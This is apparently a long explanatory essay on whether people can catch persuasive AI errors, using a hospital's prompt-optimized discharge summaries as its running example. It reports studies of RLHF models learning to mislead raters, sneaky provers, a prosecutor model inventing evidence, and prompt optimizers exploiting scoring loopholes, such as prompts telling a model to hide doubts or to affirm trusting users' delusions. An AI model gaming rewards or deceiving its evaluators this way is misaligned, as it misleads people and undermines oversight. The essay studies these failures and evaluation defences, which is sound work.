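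To see how well people could do, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question. Their majority answer matched the answer key on 93.5 percent of these questions, and on 89.1 percent of the harder half. So either the key or the majority was wrong on roughly one question in fifteen.

Errors in the answer key can't easily explain the rise in the false positive rate, because the two models chose the same answers on those questions, so any error applied to both. The reading result is therefore evidence only against hurried human judgment.

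### What a vote of three would do

A panel might seem to solve the problem, since three people should catch more mistakes than one. That depends on how likely each person is to be fooled. Suppose each rater approves a wrong output with probability *F*, that the rate is the same for every item, and that the raters err independently. A majority of three approves the output if exactly two of them do or if all three do, so its false positive rate is

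3F²(1 − F) + F³

For the reading task with the task-specific proxy, *F* was 41.0 percent before training, and a majority vote of three would lower it to about 37 percent. After training, *F* was 65.1 percent, and the same vote would raise it to about 72 percent. A panel of nine would lower the first figure to about 29 percent and raise the second to about 83 percent. A larger panel amplifies its members' tendencies, so it helps only if each member is more likely to reject a wrong output than to approve it, and hurts if approval is more likely.

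The programming figures stay below one half, so a majority vote would help there, but much less after training than before. A majority of three would lower 29.6 percent to about 21 percent, but 47.9 percent only to about 47 percent.

Real raters don't err independently. If two raters in the programming task had shared only their ability to recognize a working program, their verdicts would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Wen and colleagues measured 0.63, so the raters must have been responding to something else they shared, such as whether the program passed a few easy tests. When raters all make the same mistakes, a majority vote of three is about as accurate as one person.

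So the 72 percent is an illustration, not a forecast. But whether the doctors' errors are independent or shared, the hospital has no reason to expect that three hurried doctors would undo the effect of a more persuasive text.

### Faults in the training setup

The main challenge to the experiment comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which appeared online in December 2025 and in ICLR's 2026 program. They had intended to build on the experiment, so they first ran its published code on the reading task with the general proxy. As in the original, the proxy score rose while accuracy slipped.

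Chandna and colleagues also noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 percent of the questions. The published starting model already chose B 88.5 percent of the time. A model that understood the stories would have no reason to favor one letter, so the researchers went through the code and found two large problems.

The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 could take about 8.5 times as much text, though not the longest stories in full. Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86 to 88 percent of the cut stories as not containing enough information to answer the question.

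The reward models never saw the stories. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could score the argument only on how plausible it sounded. The model, which had seen just the opening of each story, couldn't reliably learn the right answers, and the reward models couldn't detect when it had, but a confident argument could still earn a high reward.

The paper mentions neither problem and describes its training as a standard process. Chandna and colleagues argue that most developers would consider both major bugs. They also expect the problems to exaggerate the main result, because a model can still learn to be persuasive when it can't learn to be right.

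Correctness did rise on the reading task when Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward, which complicates this argument. That training probably used the same shortened stories. If so, the model could still learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from the stories that did contain the answer or from clues in the wording of the choices.

The programming setup had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The limit itself may have encouraged the model to write dense code, which would explain why the programs were less readable. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect.

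### The corrected run

To find out what effect the faults had, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on the reading task with the general proxy. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Because Llama 2 couldn't process such long texts, they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions.

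This time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the proxy score, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52 to about 50 percent. When the model had enough information to find the right answer, giving that answer apparently raised its score more than making a wrong one sound convincing.

Several things had changed at once, so Chandna and colleagues did another run that brought back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model but kept the newer model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which the proxy rose while accuracy fell, did not return.

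The comparison between these two runs is good evidence that the missing text prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original pattern, which disappeared even with the text still missing. Chandna and colleagues go too far when they attribute the pattern "entirely" to the missing text in their summary, because either the newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference. They didn't test those two changes separately. They had a tight budget, and each run took eight specialized processors about three days.

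Their definition of the problem is also narrower than the original one because it requires accuracy to fall as the proxy rises. It would exclude a model whose accuracy stays near chance while its arguments become more convincing, even though that would be a clear case of unintended sophistry.

More importantly, they did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing than those from before training. Accuracy of 72 percent leaves 28 wrong answers in every 100. If raters approved 70 percent of those, as they did in the original experiment, about 20 of every 100 outputs would be wrong but approved. For the starting model, with 51 wrong answers and 47 percent of them approved, the figure would be about 24. In that case, the corrected training would have improved the model but made its remaining mistakes harder to catch,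 and the approval rate would exaggerate the gain.

Chandna and colleagues also did not test the task-specific proxy. Its reward model learned from human judgments but had no access to the stories either, so they see no reason to expect that setup to be sounder.

### The reply

Wen's team answered that they had designed the flaws in the reward models on purpose and described the work as a *model organism*, a biology term for a simple system that researchers create or choose for studying a problem. On this view, they built in a weak evaluator but not the deception, because they never told the model to mislead people, trained it on examples of misleading behavior or rewarded it directly for fooling a person. Developers often use imperfect scores, and the team argued that a model's ability to exploit a score doesn't make that score a deliberate invitation to deceive.

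They also defended the setup as realistic. They said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many smaller companies can't afford to train on long ones, although the leading laboratories can. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They acknowledged that intention is a matter of degree and that people could disagree about what counts as intentional.

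The reply makes a fair point that a developer who accidentally trains a model on a flawed score hasn't asked it to deceive anyone, and this is a realistic way for unintended sophistry to arise. Its defense of withholding the story from the reward model is less convincing. The human raters had three minutes with the story and the reward model never saw it, so the model was much less informed than the people it was meant to imitate. The earlier research that the team cites as a precedent also gave judges some help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations.

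One later commenter welcomed the critique but objected to the term "model organism". The commenter, like researchers who cited the paper, had read it as a study of ordinary training, and thought it showed only that faulty RLHF *might* produce a misleading model. It is reasonable to read the paper as a study of ordinary training, because Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with experiments that used deliberately fragile scores and said their own effect arose under standard practice.

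### Two claims that need different evidence

The dispute is easier to settle if the paper's conclusion is split into two claims. The first is that ordinary RLHF produces unusually convincing wrong answers. The second is that such answers, whatever their source, mislead people who judge them under time pressure.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of humanlike misbehavior in AI claim more than they have shown. Fluri, one of the three critics, helped to supervise the paper. It offers a useful way to separate evidence that a model misleads people from evidence about why it does so. The first should normally include tests on people, and the second requires researchers to change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations.

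By that standard, the critique seriously weakens the claim about ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues did change the suspected cause when they replaced the proxies with the true reward. But on the reading task, their proxies were far worse than those a developer would normally choose, and better information reversed the result in the only setup anyone has corrected. This objection applies less to the programming result, but the proxy there was a rule about easy tests, not a model of human ratings.

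The general concern doesn't depend on this experiment. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and has done so in real products trained on users' feedback. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on ratings from hired annotators, as in standard RLHF.

Later research supports part of the concern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the full question and written solution, so missing text can't explain the results. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73 percent and then fell, while the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Averaging eight verdicts to set the reward for each solution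 didn't prevent the problem, because all eight came from the same judge with the same weaknesses.

An evaluator can therefore have all the relevant information and still reward persuasive mistakes, at least when it is weaker than the model it judges. But Kenton and colleagues used only an AI judge, so their result doesn't show whether the same solutions would have fooled a person. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. But it measured how the text was worded, not whether the text led anyone to a wrong conclusion.

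The critique barely weakens the claim about hurried raters. The raters had the full passage even though the reward model didn't, and they had no way of knowing how either model had learned to write its arguments. A faulty training process can explain why the arguments were so misleading, but people still believed them. The reading task was also an unusually clean test, because raters saw the same questions and the same wrong answers with different arguments.

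That claim rests on only 45 raters and two tasks, each with a single time limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test more capable raters or more detailed feedback. Their raters also judged each output alone, while many panels compare two side by side, which might help them notice an evasive argument or make them more likely to be swayed by a polished one.

Still, the claim about raters bears most directly on the fourth premise. Since the false positive rate can rise this much without any drop in effort, the hospital can't assume that its doctors' rate has stayed the same. The critique also suggests that the engineer can check, before the panel meets, whether the AI judge is given the full discharge letters. If it scores summaries without the letters, or with only their first page, it can reward little except how believable each summary sounds.

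## Whether more time, evidence or help protects human judges

The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues worked alone and had only a few minutes per item, so better-equipped judges might not have been fooled. The hospital could pick more senior doctors, give them a free afternoon, show them the full letter, or have an AI model point out possible errors. Researchers have tried versions of each, with very different results.

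### Expert verdicts before and after the results

In an earlier study, experts on language technology rated research ideas without knowing whether a colleague or an AI agent had written them. They rated the ideas of the agent, which was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than the human ones. To see how the ideas worked out, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each. The researchers spent about 100 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

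| Average score, 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score was a forecast before the experiments and a judgment of measured results afterwards. It fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). Human ideas finished ahead on all four scores, but none of those leads is statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that the first experts overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

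An automated ranker helped choose the AI ideas. The agent wrote many more than reviewers could read, and the ranker selected the ones it scored highest, much as in best-of-n sampling. If the features that impress reviewers, such as an ambitious plan or an original-sounding method, also raised the ranker's scores, the ranker would have selected ideas that reviewers were likely to overrate. But even without selection, the agent's ideas may have looked better than they were. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to carry out ideas that the ranker had rejected.

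Other factors could explain the drop. The people who carried out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas, which may have hurt the results. However, reviewers gave both groups almost identical marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. In six of the AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned evaluation by people with automatic scoring to save time and money, and one reviewer counted this as a weakness. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions. The second set of reviewers may have been somewhat stricter, since overall scores fell for both groups, but general strictness would have lowered the human ideas' effectiveness scores too.

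The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler cause, that the first reviewers lacked evidence more than skill. They often wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. The second reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded, and also noticed high running costs and missing comparisons with earlier methods. More eminent reviewers in the first group would have lacked the same evidence. The ideas all concerned new ways to prompt language models, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other fields.

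### Twenty minutes of research

Judges who can look for evidence themselves don't always do better. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to check answers by GPT-4, then a leading model, to 48 questions. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that the model was usually but not always right. For each question, they saw the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online.

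GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. After their research, the participants were right on about 74 percent, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Research also made them more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was correct. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes.

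The untimed readers of *QuALITY* did much better, probably in part because, unlike the freelancers, they had everything they needed in the passage and had not seen a model's suggested answer before they started. The freelancers had to find the relevant rule of evidence on the internet and then recognize that it applied.

The hospital's doctors are in a better position than the freelancers, because they know medicine and the letter contains everything that the summary should report. But they could easily fall into the same habit. A doctor who reads a smooth summary first may search the letter for confirmation, find plenty, and miss the medication that the summary left out. It would be safer for each doctor to read the letter and note its main points before opening either summary.

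Recchia and colleagues also found a possible flaw in some earlier, more encouraging results. In a 2022 experiment, people who chatted with a language model answered factual questions better than either people or the model alone. The team reanalyzed the conversations and found that people did best when they asked the model nothing, and tended to do worse the longer they talked to it. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't involve catching the model's mistakes.

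### Text trained to be checked, and text trained to persuade

Another approach is to make the text easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model on school mathematics problems with known answers, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

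This matters for the fourth premise because the score measured correctness directly and gave the model no reward for convincing anyone, yet the raters' error rates still changed. A hospital that built a perfect automatic test of accuracy could therefore still end up with summaries that its doctors judge less reliably than before.

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then earns a reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, which must be correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role. In the next round, a new verifier trains on the earlier provers' solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the prover starts again against this tougher verifier.

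After several rounds, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the original's. This result is based on almost 16,000 judgments by 75 people, excluding four whose verdicts were no better than chance. However, the helpful prover got only about 60 percent of the test problems right, compared with about 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy in exchange for readability a *legibility tax*.

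The sneaky prover became harder for people to catch from round to round, even though it had trained only against a small model. That is worrying for anyone who optimizes against an AI judge, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a pilot in which 10 people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Of the two, only fatigue could explain the decline, since learning should have made people better at spotting errors.

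*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0 percent before the rewriting and 56.9 percent after it, compared with 22.3 percent for a prover trained in roughly the original way. The rewritten solutions generally looked shorter and better organized, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily. Both versions of the game also need many problems with known answers, which a hospital is unlikely to have for its summaries.

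Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what happens when the score rewards persuasion itself. They used records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. A small language model acted as the prosecutor and was supposed to argue only from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model acted as the juror and reported after each of three turns how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in that number.

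When the juror's belief started at 10 percent, the average shift grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor model and from 37 to 86 for another. The number of invented claims per trial grew even faster, from about one to more than six. The juror was also a model, so the experiment doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded people. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so fabrication didn't increase merely because nothing else worked. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of achieving the same shift.

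The same model served as juror and as the auditor that counted the invented claims. As an auditor, it could pick out fabrications in the same speeches that moved it toward conviction as a juror. Hosking and colleagues found a similar gap in people, between the overall scores they gave and their answers to a direct question about errors.

The two training experiments also suggest that an optimizer's errors become only as subtle as they need to be to score well. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier kept learning to catch mistakes, and the sneaky prover's flaws shrank from obvious nonsense to a single wrong step. In the trial experiment, where the juror didn't learn, a model with the evidence list recognized the later fabrications more easily than the early ones. If the hospital's AI judge never compares a summary with the letter, the errors may be crude enough for any doctor with the letter to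 find. A more careful AI judge would remove most of these crude errors and leave the subtle ones.

Telling the prosecutor which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalizing each forbidden tactic had a more lasting effect and cut their number by more than half, though the prosecutor also became less persuasive than it would have been without the penalty. An engineer who adds "do not invent facts" to a prompt should not expect the instruction to keep working if the score still rewards invented facts.

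### One adviser or two

A doctor who reads a persuasive summary is a little like a judge who has heard only one side of a case. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method for supervising AI called *debate*, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that lies are hard to sustain when an opponent has reason to expose them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether debate helps human judges, with 19 people, most of them members of New York University's debate team. Judges answered questions about stories from *QuALITY* without being able to read the stories. They saw only the advisers' arguments and short quotations, which software marked as genuine. Some sessions were debates between two advisers, and others had a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the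 time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing one adviser. A single adviser who lied deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but replaced the human advisers with GPT-4 Turbo. At each turn the model wrote 16 versions of its argument and another model picked the most persuasive, so these arguments were optimized text. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time when they saw only the question, 78 percent with one adviser and 88 percent with a debate.

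The most recent large test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger model. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose 507 people so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each person judged one question before and after reading the arguments.

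| Who gave the advice | Right after one adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | 49% | 58% |

GPT-4 is the exception because in 2023 it was bad at deceiving judges, so adding an opponent helped them little. When it argued alone, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent if it argued for the right one. It also used little evidence and kept repeating the same quotations.

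In the study with Claude Opus 4.5, debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged. But the study had only about 90 judges, so 58 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing, and the nine-point lead over judges who heard one adviser could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy on disputed factual claims after a debate, and debate did better than a single adviser for both human and AI judges.

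Verified quotations may explain part of the difference between the 88 percent and 58 percent results. The judges of GPT-4 Turbo could trust that a marked quotation appeared in the story, while the judges of Claude had only the debaters' word. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in a test with an AI judge, the judge's accuracy fell because an adviser could make up a version of the story that suited its answer. But the questions and the judges' prior beliefs also differed between the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

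Genuine quotations can mislead by what they leave out, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but an opponent can supply the missing passage. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence in 52 percent of the sessions where a single human adviser led the judge to the wrong answer. In debates, the most common failure was that the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped, which happened in 46 percent of the judges' errors.

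The most important question for optimized text is how more persuasive advice affects judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues strengthened the optimization by giving the model more arguments to choose from, and measured the effect on an AI judge. Stronger optimization made the judge less accurate with one adviser but more accurate in debates, where the debater with the true answer gained more from it. They suggest that accuracy fell with one adviser because ordinary training had already made the model good at defending true answers, so optimization mostly improved its defense of false ones. The human judges were also noticeably less accurate when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, but the researchers didn't test them with advice at different levels of persuasiveness.

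Similarly, taking the majority of several verdicts from the AI judge improved its accuracy by about four percentage points after debates but slightly reduced it after one-sided advice.

Discussion among the judges seems to matter less than the opposing argument. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate were right 63 percent of the time before discussing it in small groups and 62 percent afterward. Combining their judgments by vote gave 62.5 percent, and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65. The doctors should probably vote separately after reading both sides, and discuss the letters later if they want to understand their differences.

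In a small experiment with a simpler form of debate, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, an older model that was right 75 percent of the time. People who only chatted with the model were right 69 percent of the time. Those who also saw one short argument for each answer, written by the same model, were right 73 percent of the time, still no better than trusting the model. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, the paired arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but they also seem to have led people away from some correct answers.

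This also points to a limit of the larger debate studies. Their single adviser was wrong half the time by design, so trusting it was a bad strategy. Real summaries are usually right, so it is much harder to do better than by trusting them. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a method of this kind did better than people who only saw a leading model's best answer.

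### Critiques from an AI helper

The hospital could ask a model to list the possible faults in each summary for the doctors, instead of staging a debate. AI critics can be good at this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 comments by human and AI reviewers on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They marked the comments for correctness, importance and evidence, and by those marks the AI reviewers made a larger share of sound comments than the best human reviewer did. The AI reviewers also raised valid criticisms that the human reviewers missed.

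However, the AI reviewers repeated one another's points much more often than the human reviewers did. Three AI critics may therefore add little to what one provides, and doctors who all read the same critique may start to make similar judgments. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a very small example. Four people rated a paper with the help of a single AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. That paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The new ratings are much closer together, but all four people had read the same list of faults, so their agreement is hardly independent. One paper can't show how common this is. The researchers themselves raise the risk of *anchoring*, where people stay too close to the first judgment they see.

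A helper can also be wrong in the same way as the text it checks. In the experiment with 20 minutes of research, half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its own answer. Participants with the questions were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without them. Experts judged that, in the cases where GPT-4 had been wrong, only 39 percent of its questions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer. Some participants worked through the list, found that everything fitted GPT-4's answer, and took this as proof. A newer model would probably ask better questions, but it would also write more convincing answers.

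Optimization makes this risk worse if the helper and the AI judge are the same model. Suppose the judge can detect 70 of every 100 faulty summaries. The optimizer discards prompts whose faults lower the score, so the faults that remain come mostly from the 30 that the judge can't detect. When the hospital then asks the same model to advise its doctors, the model finds very few faults, even though it would have caught 70 percent of them in ordinary text. The doctors see few problems reported and check the summaries less carefully.

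A model from another company may have different blind spots from the AI judge, but the hospital shouldn't assume so. It can check by running the new helper on the pharmacist's known-answer summaries and counting how many of the AI judge's missed errors the helper catches. That count is a better measure of the helper's value than its overall accuracy. The doctors should also record a first verdict before they open the critique, so that the hospital can see how often they corrected a mistake after reading it and how often they abandoned a sound judgment.

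### What protection costs

Of the protections with good evidence behind them, giving judges access to the source takes the fewest resources, mainly reading time. A doctor may need an afternoon to read twenty discharge letters properly. Software that links each statement in the summary to a passage in the letter can save some of that time. The links would help catch invented and distorted facts but wouldn't reveal omissions, so someone still has to read the whole letter.

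Adding opposing arguments would take less time than it might seem. Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words, which takes about four minutes to read, so twenty debates would add a little over an hour to each doctor's work. One model could argue that the new summary serves the patient better and another that the old one does. Both would have to quote the letter, and software would check the quotations. Ensuring the quality of the debates would be harder. A debate protects the judge only if the honest side is good enough to find the decisive passage, and two copies of one model may both overlook it. If neither debater mentions the missing blood thinner, the doctors will read arguments about something else.

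An outcome check gives the strongest evidence and is the most expensive. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, which came to roughly $2,700 per idea and about $114,000 for all 43 ideas. Computing and the 181 reviews, at $50 each, were extra. The check also took up to three months. Nobody could do this for every prompt an optimizer tries, so it makes sense only for the last one or two candidates.

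The hospital's version would take much less time, because the purpose of a discharge summary is to tell another doctor what to do next. A general practitioner who hasn't seen the letter could read one summary and write down the patient's current medicines, the tests still to be done and the date of the next appointment. The pharmacist would then compare these notes with the record. No doctor should see both summaries of the same letter, so twenty letters would need forty readings. At ten minutes each, these would take doctors less than seven hours in total.

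No one in this check judges whether a summary is good, so a persuasive style can't win approval directly. The check can also catch a summary that leaves the reader with the wrong dose even though every statement in it is true. But it covers only the questions the hospital thought to ask. If the engineer later uses the same three questions to compute the optimizer's score, the summaries may come to answer them perfectly and leave out the patient's allergy.

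## Human checks after prompt optimization

Wen et al. and Kirchner et al. changed their models' weights, whereas the hospital's engineer changes only the prompt. If changing the prompt is less likely to make a model misleading, the fourth premise is more likely to hold for the hospital than those experiments suggest.

### A short search with a fallible judge

Prompt optimization searches much less than training does. Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well, a budget of 1,000 scored answers per run. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many before its score leveled off, and in two of the three tasks no prompt scored as high as the trained models. A shorter search has fewer chances to find text that exploits the judge. The weights also stay the same, so the model can use only the persuasive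 habits it already has. Finally, the search produces about a page of English, which people can read, unlike a change in billions of weights.

A single sentence in a prompt affects every output, as the instruction to write assertively did in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. An AI judge that favors confident, polished text, as people do, may give higher scores to prompts with such an instruction.

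A short search does not make up for a bad judge. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe a method that compares prompts in pairs and uses an AI judge to pick each winner. They tested it on sets of 20 prompts whose true accuracy they knew. When two prompts gave different answers to a geometry puzzle, the judge picked the right one only 59 percent of the time, and the search settled on prompts ranked about sixth to eighth. On a logic puzzle, the judge was right 85 percent of the time, and the search got close to the best prompt.

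### Three tasks with a built-in loophole

*Reward hacking* means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task well. To see whether GEPA would do this, Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks, each with a known flaw in its score. They compared the proxy reward, which GEPA raised, with a "true" reward that represented what they wanted, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

- **Misleading hints.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a line of computer code that seemed to give the answer away. On those questions, the proxy rewarded only the hinted answer. The true reward always went to the correct one.
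- **Trusting users.** Simulated users asked about delusional ideas, for example that new streetlights were watching them. Notes on earlier conversations showed whether each user trusted AI blindly or checked its advice. The proxy rewarded a sensible reply to skeptical users but agreement with trusting ones.
- **Word chains.** The model linked two words through a series of common phrases, then listed reasons why each link might be invalid. An AI judge read this self-criticism before marking the links, so the model could score higher by hiding its doubts.

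The word chains come closest to the hospital's situation because there the text itself influences the judge. As GEPA raised the proxy reward, the models generally used the loophole more often and the true reward fell. The table shows the highest-scoring prompts, and its last column counts only answers where the loophole was available.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Answers using the loophole |
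|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints (six versions) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 94 to 100% |
| Trusting users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These numbers are weak evidence of how often an ordinary score goes wrong, because an optimizer could succeed on this task only by making the model worse. A model that follows every hint gets half the questions wrong, so its true reward can't exceed 0.5, while the proxy reward can't exceed 0.5 if the model ignores every hint.

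In three of the four versions of the experiment, Biddulph and Carroll also told the models that rewrote the prompts (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) to look for exploits, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them. All the prompts in the table come from those three versions. Without this instruction, GEPA still tended to discover the hints, but on each of the other two tasks only one run in nine produced prompts that used the loophole more than 60 percent of the time.

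That is fairly reassuring, since nobody at the hospital is asking the optimizer to cheat. But one run in nine is still too many to ignore, and other optimizers may be worse. *PREFPO*, which introduces an optimizer of the same name, reports that the older method TextGrad gamed the evaluation criteria 86 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for its own optimizer.

### What experts can learn from the prompt

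The optimized prompts often gave blunt instructions. The best one for word chains included the line "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." The best one for trusting users told the model to sort people by how much they relied on AI, then confirm the beliefs of those who relied on it most.

Biddulph and Carroll took answers that had used the loophole and had another model, GPT-5, check whether the prompt described it. For comparison, they looked at models trained with reinforcement learning, where the only readable trace is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Among models that cheated often on word chains, the prompts described the loophole for 93 percent of such answers when the optimizer had been looking for exploits, while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it for only 1 percent. In the one ordinary run that cheated often, the prompts described the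 loophole for 32 percent of such answers. A single run isn't much evidence, but this one is the most similar to the hospital's case.

In a post about the research, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph argues that a person could reasonably inspect the result because each run ends with just one prompt. The experiments offer some support, since two people who read 45 of the optimized prompts agreed with GPT-5's labels about 90 percent of the time. But they had a written definition of the trick, so their success doesn't show that a doctor would notice a trick that nobody had described.

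Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the offending lines from the prompts, and the true reward rose while the proxy reward fell. On word chains, the share of answers using the loophole dropped from 47 to 25 percent when Gemini knew which trick to remove. It dropped only to 43 percent when Gemini had just a general description of reward hacking, although on the other two tasks the general description worked about as well. Gemini had left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that the user asked for a critique. The hospital's doctors should therefore have a plain statement of what the summaries are for when they read the prompt.

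Some instructions encourage a trick without mentioning it. One prompt told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. At the hospital, "write with the authority of a senior consultant" could remove every sign that a diagnosis was uncertain, even though it might look like a harmless note on style. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice such leftover instructions, though they didn't test this.

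Experts should also see the old prompt, because the new one doesn't show which instructions were deleted. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes running prompt optimizers for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In one case, a data error had labeled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. Following the prompt's tax rules therefore led to an answer that was scored as wrong, so the optimizer removed those rules. A lawyer comparing the two versions would probably have objected at once.

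In another of Wahi's cases, an optimizer tuning an AI judge of code quality replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unusable, so the software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. That score happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the prompt without the rubric, and only a human audit caught the problem.

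Reading the prompt can't replace reading the summaries, because a model doesn't always follow its prompt. In one version of the hint task, the prompt instructed the model to repeat an earlier answer, but the user's message told it not to rely on that answer, and the model often followed the user's message. A prompt can also show no sign of a fault that the model already had. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticized its own work under any prompt, so the optimizer didn't need to add an instruction against doing so.

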